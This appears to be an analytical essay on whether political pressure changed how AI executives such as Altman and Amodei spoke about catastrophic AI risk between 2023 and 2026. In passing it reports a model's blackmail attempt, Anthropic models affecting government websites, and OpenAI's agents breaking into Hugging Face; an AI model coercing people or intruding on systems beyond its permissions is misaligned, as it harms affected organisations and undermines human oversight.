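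The study can't show much about the administration's effect, because only one of its 14 texts dates from after Trump's return. Google's Sundar Pichai wrote it for the Paris summit. In 2020 he had argued that good regulation would consider safety, fairness and accountability, and in 2025 he wanted policy that addressed risks "without stymying innovation". The release of ChatGPT between the two texts might explain the change, and Pérez-Urbina warns that an author's texts may also differ because of their audience and purpose. The study's score measures faith in technology, and an executive can have a lot of it while still warning about extinction.

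Amodei changed what he said about AI risk right after an attack from Sacks. Early in the administration, Anthropic had called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity" and asked for more urgency, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025). In June 2025 Amodei was still writing about a model's blackmail attempt, but he left such dangers out of his October reply to Sacks.

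If Sacks caused that omission, the effect was short-lived. Amodei published a long essay about catastrophic dangers three months later.

### Officials and other audiences

In November 2025, OpenAI published an account of the technology that was more worried than Altman's testimony six months earlier. It said it treated the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic", and that research could help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) includes the passage in a later edition of its survey. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, but it was quoting the company directly.

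OpenAI published this a few weeks after Sacks attacked Anthropic for its warnings, so it seems unlikely that seeing Anthropic attacked had silenced its main rival. The publication suggests that OpenAI was willing to tell readers of its website something that Altman had left out of his Senate testimony. The comparison is less certain because OpenAI might have become more worried in the six months between the two documents.

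OpenAI's tone was inconsistent, however. In April, Fortune (2026) quoted Chris Lehane, the company's policy chief, contrasting people who expect AI to bring a life of leisure with "the doomers", who he said had a "very negative and dark view of humanity". "Doomer" was the administration's favorite insult, and Lehane used it two months after the Pentagon expelled Anthropic. But the word was already common in the industry, and he also criticized the optimists.

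In September 2026, Trump told the United Nations that the US "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI. The next day, Altman and Amodei asked the Security Council for global cooperation on safety and warned that humans could lose control of AI. Altman argued that no catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%. He said companies should not train a model unless they can make a strong case that it will stay under human control.

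Foreign ministers were a more sympathetic audience than Cruz's committee, so we can't assume Altman would have said the same to the Senate. But he contradicted the president in public, in New York, a day after the president had spoken, and an executive afraid of Trump would have chosen a less prominent occasion.

Amodei may have been less open in private. He attended Trump's gathering of technology executives on September 29 without disclosing safety incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites, according to Curi. The company told officials on October 8 and published a blog post the following evening. One official said, "They were hiding the ball." Anthropic says it briefed the White House and the affected agencies after finishing its reviews.

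If the official is right, Amodei was willing to warn publicly about humanity's future but not to tell the president about a smaller, more embarrassing problem. The episode is weak evidence that he feared political punishment, because companies have reasons to delay bad news about their own products under any administration, and an unfinished review is a common reason.

### Companies that depend on the government

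Musk took only hours to endorse Amodei's call for a slowdown, although SpaceX had described its relationships with federal agencies as critical when it went public in June. His endorsement counts against the idea that fear of losing government business keeps executives quiet, since that fear should most affect those with the most to lose. But Musk is an imperfect test, because his long friendship with Sacks and his time in Trump's government may have made him feel safer than Amodei did.

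Huang is stronger evidence that the pressure worked, because Nvidia needs Washington's permission to sell advanced chips to China, and he opposed both a slowdown and new laws. But a slowdown could hurt his sales under any president. Zuckerberg also opposed a slowdown, and the White House had given him a seat on its science and technology council. But Meta's leaders didn't sign the extinction statement in 2023, when signing would have pleased the Biden White House. They seem to have disagreed with it all along.

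Anthropic is the most outspoken company and sells little to the government, but its fit with the theory is misleading because it might sell more if the Pentagon hadn't expelled it.

Many people in the industry also like the administration's policy. ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026) described founders and venture capitalists at San Francisco's Tech Week in October as "ebullient" about the White House's hands-off approach to regulation. A founder who thinks the risk is small and the rules are a nuisance has little reason to talk about extinction, even without threats from Washington.

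### When the warnings returned

Amodei resumed his warnings in January 2026, although the politics had hardly improved. Trump had just ordered a legal campaign against state AI laws, and Anthropic was arguing with the Pentagon over how it could use Claude. Altman joined the calls for a slowdown in September, two months after OpenAI's own agents had attacked Hugging Face. He then warned the Security Council, nine days after Trump called such fears a hoax.

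In both cases the executive spoke up while the president's policy was still hostile, which suggests that their view of the danger mattered more to them than his approval. Moreno asked Amodei in October to change how he talked about AI, but in November Amodei published a second essay asking for legal speed limits.

Politics may still have made it easier for Altman to warn about AI. Vance and Bessent had been alarmed about Mythos since April, so an executive who warned about AI was no longer contradicting every senior official. Altman, Musk and Hassabis also spoke on the same day as Amodei, and the administration would have found it much harder to blacklist four of the country's leading developers than one. The executives may also have expected Democrats to win the midterms, which were seven weeks away.

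OpenAI's and Anthropic's actions were less dramatic than their leaders' statements. ABC News noted that both companies had released new models since the first calls to "pace the frontier". Altman and Amodei had promised to slow down when they recognized a threat, not to stop releasing models, so the releases didn't break that promise. But they do mean the speeches are a poor guide to how much the two leaders had changed their plans.

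### Changed words and changed positions

In May 2025, Altman said little about danger and withdrew his support for a licensing system. In October 2025, Amodei changed his vocabulary but kept his positions.

By September 2026, Altman's language was stronger than anything he had told the Senate in 2023, but he had not fully returned to the policy he supported then. Stanciuc described him asking for common standards for testing and human oversight, fast reporting of incidents and ways for countries to verify compliance, but did not mention an agency that could revoke a company's license. If the change of administration had a lasting effect on Altman, it was probably on the rules he would support.

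*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) tracked short phrases on OpenAI's website and found a fivefold jump in safety language in 2023 and 2024, with terms such as "safety risk". By mid-2025 the typical phrases were more procedural, such as "safety check" and "safety testing". This change could reflect an effort to sound less alarming, or just that OpenAI had more products to test. The phrases also cover everyday safety problems, so they don't measure how often OpenAI mentioned catastrophe.

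The Financial Times' count of risk language compared Anthropic and OpenAI in a single year, so it also can't show whether either company had become quieter about risk. A better study would count only statements about mass death or loss of control and compare what each executive told similar audiences before and after January 2025.

### Other explanations

Competition explains Altman's 2025 testimony quite well. When he first testified, ChatGPT was, in his words, "a curiosity". By 2025 more than 500 million people used it every week, and a rule that delayed a new model would have cost OpenAI far more than it would have then. Stargate also gave him a reason to sound optimistic to investors. Both pressures remained in September 2026, when he started warning again, so something else must have outweighed them.

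The attack on Hugging Face was new evidence of danger, and it probably explains the timing in September better than any change in the White House does. Altman could no longer treat loss of control as a remote possibility after his own company's agents had broken into another firm. Amodei also cited the attack when he called for a slowdown.

Curi cited a poll in which a majority of Americans saw AI as bad for society. Executives might respond to such opinion by talking up AI's benefits, or by presenting themselves as the responsible people in a dangerous business. PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that experts and former government evaluators who spoke to the Associated Press suspected the second. To them, Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to be seeking public favor and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules.

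In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026), Kayser-Bril, a journalist at the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, argues that AI companies try to avoid regulation by flooding the debate with possible future risks. Kayser-Bril contrasts this with US cigarette companies, which responded to evidence against smoking in 1953 by calling for more research.

If that were right, executives should warn most when regulation seems likely. Altman's record fits well. He warned in 2023, when senators wanted rules, and said little in May 2025, when the committee's chairman wanted as few as possible. He warned again in September 2026, when some legislators were pressing Congress to act, but he had also just had a serious accident, which would have led an honest executive to speak up then too. Amodei's record fits poorly, because he issued some of his starkest warnings in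 January 2026, while the White House was trying to prevent regulation.

The new administration probably made it easier for Altman to drop his support for licensing in 2025, although competition was already pushing him that way. Sacks's attack probably made Amodei more guarded for a few weeks or months. By late 2026, both men were warning more strongly than before Trump took office.

### Statements nobody made

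Altman and Amodei may not be representative. They run companies that the government wants to use and investors want to own, so they can survive a quarrel with the president. A researcher on a work visa or the head of a small defense contractor has much less protection, and reporters rarely track what such people say.

If some executives kept quiet about catastrophic risk, the public record won't show it. Suppose ten executives plan to mention catastrophe in a speech, and four cut the passage because of what happened to Anthropic. The public hears six warnings, the same number as if only six had planned to give one. The four have little reason to admit what they cut, since doing so could cause the trouble they were trying to avoid.

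The 38 employees of major AI companies who supported Anthropic in court predicted this kind of self-censorship, but their prediction doesn't show that it happened. Some investors did keep quiet during the Pentagon dispute, but they were holding back criticism of Amodei, so their silence protected him.

Dated speech drafts and interviews with former speechwriters and lobbyists would be much better evidence. It would also help to compare AI executives with the heads of banks, drug companies and other businesses under the same president. If they all became more careful in 2025, Altman's caution before the Senate may have had little to do with AI. Pérez-Urbina studied only technology leaders and investors, so that work doesn't provide this comparison.
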